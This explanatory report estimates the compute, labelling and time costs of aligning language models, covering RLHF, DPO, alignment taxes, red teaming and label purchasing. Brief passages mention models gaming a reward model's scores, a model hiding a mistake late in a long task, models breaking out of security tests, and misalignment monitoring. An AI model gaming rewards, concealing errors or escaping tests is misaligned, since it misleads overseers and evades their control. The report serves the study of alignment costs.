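# Compute and data costs as limits on AI alignment methods

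## What alignment training consists of and what it uses up

AI alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. For language models, much of this work happens during training. Developers show the model good answers, ask people to compare its responses, adjust it towards the responses people prefer, and then attack it to find where it still misbehaves. These steps use computing power, human judgement and researchers' time, and they take weeks. The mix of resources varies greatly between steps, so an estimate of the cost of alignment has to start with the individual steps.

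### The training pipeline

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power, which developers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or GPU-hours (an hour's work by one of the specialised chips that train models). The model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict the next token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word. This stage requires very little human judgment. The larger version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

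Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about faith-based charities, internet gambling and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute built on the same base model, gives the name and his dates in office, then stops. This difference comes from post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, for both skills and behaviour.

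Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and learns the form an answer should take. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method many others copied, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other models. Computation has thus replaced much of the human work in this step. Researchers still have to experiment with training settings. The Olmo team tried four learning rates (a setting for how far each update moves the model) side by side for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours testing the results and choosing among them.

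Next, the fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the best one. Each such judgement is a preference label, and InstructGPT's recipe required roughly 100,000. This step takes little compute beyond generating the responses, but the developer has to recruit, instruct and pay the people who judge them. In the September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes engaging workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A developer can also have a model judge the responses, a method called AI feedback, which replaces wages with compute.

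Labels become less useful as models change. They help most when they are on-policy data, meaning judgements on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, because those responses contain the mistakes that need correcting, and a new model makes new mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production teams rarely go through the pipeline only once and keep updating the preference data, reward models and safety policies.

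Having people judge every response a model writes during training would be too expensive for any developer, so developers train a reward model, which learns from the preference labels to score responses in place of a person. Training it takes compute and some researcher time but no further human judgements. Teams can also use an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses a publicly available one instead of one trained on new labels. A team that does this spends nothing on human labelling at that stage, although someone paid for the judgements used to train the reward model.

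Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to work. The model in training produces rollouts, complete attempts at a prompt from first token to last. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In symbols, training maximises

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π₀)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, E is the average over many rollouts, and D measures how far the model π has drifted from its starting point π₀. The weight β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a model that chases its score too hard ends up with high-scoring answers that people dislike. Theory gives little help in choosing such settings, so researchers run the stage several times. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that in every post-training stage of Olmo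 3 more than nine tenths of the compute went to experiments and failed attempts before the final run. They also found that the chips doing the actual learning in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for other chips to finish writing rollouts.

This sequence, from preference labels to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and is the best-known form of preference training. Another form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses less compute. It still needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train on, but *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop.

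A second kind of reinforcement learning, now used alongside RLHF, takes its reward from a program that checks the result, such as a maths answer or a piece of code, so nobody has to judge it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, reports that teams using this method for reasoning and agent training often skip preference training entirely. They can't so easily skip supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning only strengthens attempts that the model already makes. The guide describes a search agent that wrote only malformed queries, so every rollout failed the format check and the reward stayed flat until fine-tuning taught the agent to write valid ones. A big reinforcement learning bill in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of big spending on human preferences.

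Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, in order to find failures and collect data for training against them. Some of this is ordinary paid work, but some needs people who are hard to find. Anthropic had specialists probe Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons, and in a related exercise it paired five PhD-level biologists with language-model experts for 16 hours to work on defences against engineered pathogens. Small panels give rough measurements. Of three chemistry experts whose ratings Anthropic describes, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and the third scored it zero. Developers also automate the search for failures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions new rounds of automated red teaming with the company's latest internal attackers. In an automated audit, one model invents scenarios for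 another and a third judges whether the tested model misbehaved, so the main input is compute.

Evaluation is the last item on the list, but it happens throughout training. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training as well as the final version. For dangerous capabilities, it also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. These tests use compute, especially when answers are long, and they also take days. OpenAI doesn't let its own staff use a new Astra-class model until an alignment evaluation is finished.

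Post-training can take many days even when it uses little compute. *EngGPT2* (2026), an open model, used only 4,000 of its roughly 250,000 GPU-hours on post-training, yet that stage lasted around ten days. Post-training consists of many small jobs that generate text, synchronise and stop for tests, and extra chips do little to shorten it. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluated model, some 47 for pretraining and nine for post-training. Unstable hardware stretched an 18-hour DPO sweep over several days. The nine days leave out much of the work, because the team had already settled the recipe on smaller models before the 56 days began.

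### Three alignment taxes

An alignment tax is the extra money or time an aligned system takes, or the performance it loses, compared with an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes, no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and the maximum tax, where alignment makes the system useless. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the taxes between these extremes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

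A performance tax is a loss of ability. For example, when Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, while Mythos 5, its twin without those safeguards, scores far higher, according to Anthropic's June 2026 system card.

A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including code, labellers, compute and researchers' salaries. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on.

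A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. Leike estimates this at about nine months for GPT-3, and at three months once OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra compute the aligned model needs, when in use, to make up for it. If the model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the compute, a tax of 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on one task in ten, Leike gives a tax of 40%, but that figure counts all four attempts. Counting only the three extra ones, as the 100% example does, gives 30%. The same measure works for safeguards that run beside the model. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for customers for signs of misalignment, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and the monitoring uses compute for as long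 as people use the model.

The performance tax of alignment training can be negative, meaning that the training improves performance. OpenAI's human evaluators preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, because the smaller model had been trained to follow instructions.

### Separating alignment cost from capability cost

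Each of these taxes is defined relative to an unaligned version of the same system, which developers seldom build for comparison. They do a single post-training run that improves several things together. When a labeller prefers a correct, polite answer to a wrong, rude one, that one label reflects both correctness and politeness. Lambert reports that the preference stage of Tülu 3 made the model much better at chat and also improved skills such as mathematics and coding. The last stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined checkable problems with preference reward models in one run.

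Alignment also happens outside post-training. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading of its reinforcement learning. Pretraining costs are not broken down to show how much went toward making the model safer. The EngGPT2 accounts list fine-tuning and alignment as a single item.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why safety and capability are so closely linked. It treats a model's internal state as a point in a space of many dimensions, in which safety is one direction and each capability is another. The tax rate for a capability is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and that of safety. At 90 degrees the rate is zero, and training can change safety without affecting the capability. At 60 degrees it is 0.25, and a developer who leaves the capability unchanged can still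 get √(1 − 0.25), or about 87%, of the safety gain otherwise available. At a rate of 1, neither can change without the other. Because the rate is a square, it measures only how strongly the two are linked. Whether the link reduces the capability or improves it depends on which way the directions point. The theory assumes that safety and capabilities behave like straight directions inside a model. It fits earlier findings that alignment training harms reasoning more than other skills, though Young does not count them as evidence for it.

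An estimator can give two figures for the cost of alignment. The high figure includes all of post-training, along with red teaming and safety testing. The low figure includes only what the developer would not have paid for in a product with no safety goals, such as red teaming, refusal training and monitoring. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshots offer a usable dividing line, since the work between such a snapshot and the released model is mostly safety work. This line leaves out helpfulness training, although getting a model to be helpful was itself an alignment problem a few years ago. The gap between the two figures can be very wide. Leike's 5 to 20% for InstructGPT is a high figure. The low figure might be close to zero, because most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to the raw model, so OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to pay for much of the work anyway.

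### When a cost becomes a bottleneck

A cost can be large without limiting anything. Here a bottleneck is a cost that meets at least one of three tests.

The share test checks whether a cost takes up a growing part of the total budget with each generation of models. Suppose labels cost 2% of a model's budget, and with each generation the budget doubles while the label bill triples. The share rises to 3%, then 4.5%, and would exceed the whole budget after ten generations. If both doubled, the label bill would still grow in dollars, but its share would stay at 2%. A single rise proves little, so the test needs a trend over several generations. Leike thought that most of the development tax did not depend on the size of the model, in which case its share falls as models grow.

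An input meets the supply test if money cannot buy it in the amount and quality the method needs. Expert labor does not meet this test, even when it is expensive, as long as higher pay attracts more experts. Labels for a task do meet it when no person can reliably judge the answers, because a bigger budget then buys more labels but no more information. Leike expected that models would become capable enough to take on such tasks, and that evaluating their work would then require AI help.

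The schedule test is whether a step takes longer than the release schedule allows. According to *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (Sullivan, 2026), Anthropic released a flagship model every 46 days on average in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to September, while OpenAI's average gap rose from 46 days to 51. Many of these releases were cheaper or repackaged versions of an earlier flagship, and the gap between wholly new flagships hardly changed, so that gap is the better yardstick for alignment work that has to start afresh. Steps can also overlap, so a three-month pipeline can feed a release every 26 days if three or four of them run at once, though this takes more staff and chips. A step therefore meets the test only if it causes a delay that overlapping cannot remove.

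Such delays occur. Both companies briefly paused work on new systems after models broke out of security tests in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the training of its newest model by at least six weeks to meet safety standards, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Six weeks is longer than the company's recent average gap between flagship models of any kind. Anthropic is also testing a rule that bars each new frontier model from research on improving later models for 14 days after its training ends.

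## Estimating the compute for preference training

A first estimate of the compute in a reinforcement learning run requires four numbers: the number of prompts, rollouts per prompt, tokens per rollout, and arithmetic operations per token. The team chooses how many prompts and rollouts to use and can cap the length of each rollout. The arithmetic per token depends on the size of the model and how many times the training loop processes each token.

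### One turn of the loop

*RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) divides each iteration of the loop into generation, preparation and learning. Preparation includes two jobs with separate compute requirements, so the arithmetic is easier to follow in four steps: generate, score, compare and update.

The model in training first generates its responses, one token at a time. Each token takes a forward pass, which is one run through the whole network. The pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 2P FLOP per token, where P is the number of parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion operations to generate one token.

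The reward model then scores each response, which also takes a forward pass. A reward model as large as the model being trained therefore adds another 2P per token. According to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, each reinforcement learning stage needed 32 extra GPUs throughout to run the judge models that did the scoring.

Next, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of each token in the same response. The difference between the two models' probabilities is used to calculate the drift penalty, D in the training objective given earlier. This third forward pass adds another 2P.

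In the last step, the update, the model makes one more forward pass and then a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so an update takes about 6P operations per token. Pretraining repeats this operation, so engineers estimate its compute as six times the number of tokens times the number of parameters. The rule dates from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, and the Olmo team used it in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) to compare its models with others.

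The four steps add up to 2P + 2P + 2P + 6P = 12P, which gives

reinforcement learning compute = prompts × rollouts per prompt × tokens per rollout × 12P

pretraining compute = pretraining tokens × 6P

Dividing one by the other gives the share:

share of pretraining = 2 × rollout tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

Preference training's share of compute doesn't depend on the parameter count P. A model ten times larger needs ten times as much compute for both pretraining and preference training, so the share changes only when one of the token counts does.

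The 12P figure is for a full loop with a large reward model. When a program checks the answers, scoring takes almost no compute and the total falls to about 10P. Also dropping the comparison with the starting model reduces it to 8P. A small reward model reduces compute about as much as a program does, but P then no longer cancels exactly. The total rises if a judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, which takes far more than one forward pass, or if the algorithm updates the model several times on each batch of rollouts.

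### A chat run and an agent run

Pretraining a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each token that goes through the reinforcement learning loop takes 12 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP. The table compares chat training, where this model answers a million prompts once each, with agent training, where it makes 64 attempts at each of 100,000 long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large piece of software.

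| | Chat training | Agent training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or tasks | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Rollouts for each | 1 | 64 |
| Tokens per rollout | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Total rollout tokens | 1 billion | 640 billion |
| Compute at 12P | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Share of pretraining | 0.02% | 13% |

The agent run uses a tenth as many prompts as the chat run but 640 times as many tokens, because its rollouts are 100 times longer and it has 64 times as many per prompt. Chat training would need 640 million responses to use 13% of pretraining compute. Rollout length matters most because it has the most room to grow. At 500,000 tokens per rollout, the same 100,000 tasks would use 64% of pretraining compute.

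Most agent training teaches skills, so the whole 13% doesn't belong in an estimate of the compute used for alignment. But the same calculation applies to alignment work on agents. If a model tends to hide a mistake near the end of a long task, the developer has to run the whole task before there is anything to correct. Developers can use less compute by scoring behaviour on rollouts they are already generating to train skills. The extra compute is then for one more model to read the rollouts, at about 2P per token, or roughly 2% of pretraining in the agent example. Anthropic's practice seems to allow for this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that teaches the company's models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

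### From operations to chip time

The formula counts operations, but what a developer pays for chips also depends on several other factors, most of which make reinforcement learning more expensive than the formula suggests.

The 2P and 6P figures assume a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should include only those. Compute per token also rises in very long rollouts, because in most designs each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Wei and colleagues note that the responses of most large reasoning models get longer during training, so an estimate based on the starting length will be too low.

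The larger gap comes from how efficiently the chips are used. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts FLOP into money, it assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, where they spend much of their time writing text one token at a time. On Nvidia's H800 chip, which peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the agent run would take 1.1 to 4.3 million GPU-hours and pretraining 4.8 to 11 million. The agent run uses 13% as many FLOP as pretraining, but at the middle of each speed range it would take about 26% as much chip time.

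A team that has its hardware records can use the same relation in reverse to estimate the FLOP. Thomson's developers multiplied the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the average utilisation, which is the hardware-based method in the guidelines for the EU's AI Act. They counted the judge models' 32 GPUs separately.

Olmo 3 allows a direct test of the formula, because Morrison and colleagues published both token counts and GPU-hours. The larger reasoning model was pretrained on roughly 6 trillion tokens and processed about 18.7 billion in reinforcement learning, which the formula puts at about 0.6% of pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning actually used 95,900 GPU-hours against 1,050,287 for pretraining, or about 9%, some 15 times the estimate. The formula is even further off for the chat version, which processed 564 million tokens. It gives 0.02% of pretraining,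 as in the chat example above, but the measured share of GPU-hours was 0.5%.

Epoch AI's utilisation ranges can explain a factor of seven at most. Much of the rest is probably time that chips spent waiting. The reasoning model's rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768, so a few very long ones delayed the rest, and generation took about eight times as long as the update that followed it. For the chat model, the team assigned equal GPU-hours to updating and generating, although the updating chips had little work.

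Better engineering can remove some of this waste. Wei and colleagues found that a small model writing four responses per prompt spent about 22% of its GPU time processing the same prompts again. Their scheduling system reduced the cost of training by up to 45%, though they tested it only on two machines and in simulation. A large developer has strong reasons to fix such problems, so Olmo's factor of 15 is better treated as a high estimate. Applying factors of 2 to 15 to the agent run gives between a quarter of pretraining's chip time and almost twice pretraining's chip time, so an estimate of 13% that leaves out this factor can be far too low.

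DPO takes little compute. Its final runs for the two larger Olmo 3 models took 661 and 775 GPU-hours, less than 0.1% of pretraining compute.

### InstructGPT and the rest of the bill

OpenAI published the compute for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest version took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Together, the two alignment stages used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

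By the formula, 60 petaflop/s-days at 12P corresponds to about 2.5 billion tokens for a model with InstructGPT's 175 billion parameters. The true number of rollout tokens was lower, because OpenAI mixed some further pretraining into this stage to protect the model's other skills. This estimate is not far from the billion tokens in the chat example, but the compute is about 80 times larger as a share of pretraining, mainly because GPT-3's pretraining run was much smaller. The 6P rule puts that run at about 300 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the 10 trillion in the example. The same reinforcement learning run would use 0.05% as much compute as a 10-trillion-token pretraining run. Since 2022, chat-style preference training has come to use less compute relative to pretraining, largely because pretraining runs have grown.

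OpenAI's researchers concluded that aligning a model cost little compared with pretraining one, and that for their customers' tasks more alignment work was a better investment than a larger model. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, which is three to eleven times the compute figure of 1.8%. The compute figure covers only the final training runs of one model. Leike's estimate adds people and failed experiments, and compares the total with everything OpenAI spent to develop GPT-3, which also included more than one training run. The two figures therefore can't be used to check each other, and subtracting them would not give the cost of the people.

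Leike expected his percentage to shrink as models grow, whereas the compute share stays fixed as long as rollout tokens grow at the same rate as pretraining tokens. But agent training makes rollout tokens grow faster than pretraining tokens.

### The price of one task

Another way to estimate compute is to start from the cost of a single task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, did this for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells reinforcement learning tasks. They assumed 64 attempts at each task, as in the training of DeepSeek R1, and 500,000 tokens per attempt. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, xAI's price to customers for Grok 4 output. The result is 500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 of compute per task per run. If developers reuse each task in five runs, the total is $2,400 per task.

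The 500,000 tokens were a forecast made in August 2025 for about a year ahead. It was based on an estimated average of around 100,000 for leading developers at the time, which was expected to grow fivefold. At 100,000 tokens, a task costs $96 per run and $480 over five runs.

Using a sale price as the cost of compute is reasonable if the developer could otherwise have sold the capacity, which is the reason Erdil and colleagues give. The sale price overstates the cost if the chips would have stood idle, and it leaves out the update step. At $15 per million tokens, the agent run's 640 billion tokens would sell for $9.6 million, which is close to a rough estimate of the hardware cost. The GPU-hours estimated from Epoch AI's utilisation range would cost between $2 million and $9 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

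Erdil and colleagues use the compute figure to argue that developers should spend a similar amount on tasks, because cheap tasks waste expensive compute. This argument suits a company that sells expensive tasks, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. Developers also seem to be spending heavily. Barber and Denain reported that Anthropic had discussed paying over $1 billion for such tasks and their environments in a single year.

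### Reinforcement learning's share in 2026

Olmo 3 remains the most detailed public account of how a developer divides its compute. Across the final runs for all its models, reinforcement learning used about 8% of the GPU-hours. With experiments and failed runs included, the share rises to 17%, about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The RL runs were also easy to extend. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues kept their best run going for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, up to 113,000 GPU-hours. (This may overlap with the GPU-hours that Morrison and colleagues report, so the two shouldn't be added.)

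Most of that 17% went to training on tasks with checkable answers. The DPO stage, which is preference training in the narrower sense, took 0.8% of the total, including all its experiments. Neither share includes the 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used on older, slower chips to generate synthetic data, some of it for the preference stage.

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, reported a much higher share. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor gave no absolute figures, and post-training would exceed pretraining more easily if the base model's pretraining run was small. Still, the report shows that the share can exceed 100% in a commercial product.

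Part of the difference may come from the quality of the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, the best split gave nearly everything to pretraining, because reinforcement learning improved weak models very little. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. On one measure, how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, larger models gained little from extra reinforcement learning and sometimes got slightly worse. These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so the percentages won't carry over, but the pattern explains why a developer with a strong base model would shift compute towards reinforcement learning.

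The companies with the largest models don't publish how much of their training compute goes to preference training. The closest available figure is an upper limit. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic clarified on X that this includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Because the statement covers only most of the models, the very largest may have used more. An estimate for these developers has to be built up from tokens and chip time.

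### Whether more reinforcement learning pays

How far the share will rise depends partly on how much the extra compute improves models. In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that it improves them very little. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times more compute for reasoning while answering raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope. By this measure, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord found a similar slope in the training curve of o3, o1's successor, where a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

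Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little to learn from. In pretraining, the model learns from every token what should have come next. In reinforcement learning, a rollout of many thousands of tokens may provide only one signal, whether the result was right or wrong. He estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

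The gains were cheap at first because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, doing ten times more of it raises the total training bill by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, doing ten times more multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimated that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more reinforcement learning, which no developer could afford. He expected progress to come instead from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

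Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that more thinking time is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer outputs useful. It disputes Ord's numbers. OpenAI had removed the figures from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord had to read slopes from a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of total costs. In a study of smaller runs, one algorithm had more than twice the slope of a common alternative. If better algorithms can double the slope, Ord's 10,000-fold requirement falls to about 100-fold.

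Epoch AI also argued that the burden on users fades, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025 one model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December a newer model needed about 5 million, and cost a third as much after accounting for the difference in token prices. Epoch AI cautioned that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than on real work.

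Later figures support parts of both positions. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on a combined capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost identical after pretraining, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5, whose pretraining was clearly better, scored only 137. So reinforcement learning delivered large gains that extra pretraining had not. But o3, which The Decoder reported used ten times the reasoning compute of o1, scored only 6.5 points higher, less than half of o1's lead over GPT-4o. That fits Ord's view that early gains take little compute and later ones take much more, though OpenAI also changed other things between these models.

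Ord's argument also assumed that pretraining had stopped improving much. A companion essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, describes "markedly little progress" in scaling pretraining after GPT-4. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, data that OpenAI published in November 2026 show pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, although Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. If pretraining compute is growing again, reinforcement learning can expand for longer before it dominates total training compute.

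Both sides of this exchange measured ability, mostly in mathematics, rather than how much reinforcement learning it takes to make a model more honest or less reckless. InstructGPT's behaviour changed a lot after a run that used under 2% as much compute as pretraining. The slopes are therefore weak evidence of how much preference training a model needs. Longer outputs do increase the compute that training takes. Olmo 3's reasoning model processed 33 times as many reinforcement learning tokens as the chat version, partly because its answers were longer. If a reasoning model wrote 30 times as many tokens per answer, the million-prompt chat run would use 0.6% as much compute as pretraining instead of 0.02%, for the same training goal.

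## Estimating the cost of human preference labels

The compute estimates so far leave out the cost of paying people to judge a model's responses. In chat-style preference training, that labor usually costs far more than the compute. The total depends on how many labels a developer buys, the price per label, how many labels it discards, and how often it needs new labels for a new model.

### How developers buy labels

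Developers usually buy preference labels from a vendor that recruits, trains and pays the labellers. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes the purchase from the buyer's side. Vendors can organise a limited number of workers at once, so they favour large budgets and well-known customers, and a newcomer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win a customer. Some buyers received the data they had contracted for only after threatening legal or financial action.

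Once the contract is settled, the buyer and the vendor agree on written instructions that define a better response and cover awkward cases. These documents are rarely public, but OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, which Lambert describes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* as pages of guidance on ranking responses by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. The vendor then schedules its workers. Buyers have to book weeks ahead for people who can judge maths or code. A buyer can't always postpone the labelling, because the vendor plans its workforce weeks or months in advance.

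Labels arrive in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. In the first weeks, the buyer checks the labels, the two sides narrow down what they want, and the buyer can expect to throw out a larger share of the batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. Deliveries continue even if the buyer's training system isn't ready by then, so the team pays for judgements on responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that no final model used.

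In *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at roughly $5 to $20. At that price, a $500,000 contract buys 25,000 to 100,000 labels. A team that receives them in six equal batches and discards the first batch and half of the second keeps three quarters of them, or about 19,000 to 75,000.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nvidia and Scale AI, a large vendor, excluded about half of the ratings of model responses they collected. Nvidia bought the ratings through Scale AI from about 1,000 workers in the United States. At least three people rated each response, and two more joined when the first three disagreed strongly. Early agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.706 after the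 team clarified the guidelines and removed the work of unreliable raters, and to 0.791 after it dropped the tenth of the samples with the widest disagreements. The finished dataset covered 10,681 prompts with two responses each.

The contract determines whether the buyer pays separately for that excluded half. A vendor that charges for each finished label includes its own rejects in the price, while one that charges by the hour or by the judgement bills the buyer for them directly. An estimate should therefore add the cost of discarded work only if the quoted price doesn't already cover it.

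### Why a new model needs new labels

As training improves the chat model, its responses become less like the ones people labelled, and the reward model's scores become less accurate. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on that family of models, reports that this decline can be quick. Meta collected fresh labels on responses from the latest version before each new round of tuning.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last held 249,356, because Meta kept adding workers and they got faster with practice. The last three batches made up 45% of the total.

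Later labels also took more work and carried less information. Meta asked for longer conversations as the project went on, so the average example grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. As the models writing the responses improved, the two responses in each pair became harder to tell apart, and workers marked many more pairs as nearly equal. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the workers on about 81% of pairs where one response was significantly better, but on only 55% of near-ties, where guessing would get 50%. Later labels bought at the same price may therefore be less useful to a developer.

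Old labels keep some value. Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness labels, mixed with safety labels and public datasets collected on other companies' models, and it saw no harm from including the public data. Because new labels were added to the existing ones, the recurring cost is for additional labels, not for replacing the whole dataset. Meta continued the practice with its next model family, changing the pool of models every week when it collected preferences on image tasks, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Workers could also correct mistakes in the better response, but Meta left this optional because it slowed collection.

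How often a developer has to buy new labels depends on how much its models change. According to Lambert, labels stay useful within a family of models, so a cheaper or lightly updated version can reuse many of its predecessor's labels. Only wholly new models are likely to need an entirely new set. A developer that needed a new set for every release, and released flagship models as often as Anthropic recently has (every 26 days on average), would have to run its six-week contracts in parallel.

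### What Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 cost

Meta disclosed how many comparisons it bought for Llama 2 but not what it paid. The best-known dollar figures are outside estimates by Lambert. His first estimate, in Interconnects' *Llama 2*, puts the preference data at about $25 million at market rates in the summary, but the body gives a corrected figure of more than $8 million. On 19 July 2023 Lambert explained that he had overestimated by a factor of two because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons. Divided by Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, the two figures come to about $18 and $6 per label.

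In a 2025 post, Lambert estimated the total cost of post-training, including staff and compute as well as data, at $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, released in 2024. According to Lambert, the two used similar amounts of preference data, and the increase came from bigger models and a post-training team of about 200 people. At an assumed $250,000 each, that team alone would cost $50 million a year.

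At $5 to $20 per label, Llama 2's 1.4 million labels would have cost between $7 million and $28 million. The top of that range is higher than Lambert's estimate for all of its post-training. If his estimate is about right, Meta paid an average price per label nearer the bottom of the $5 to $20 range.

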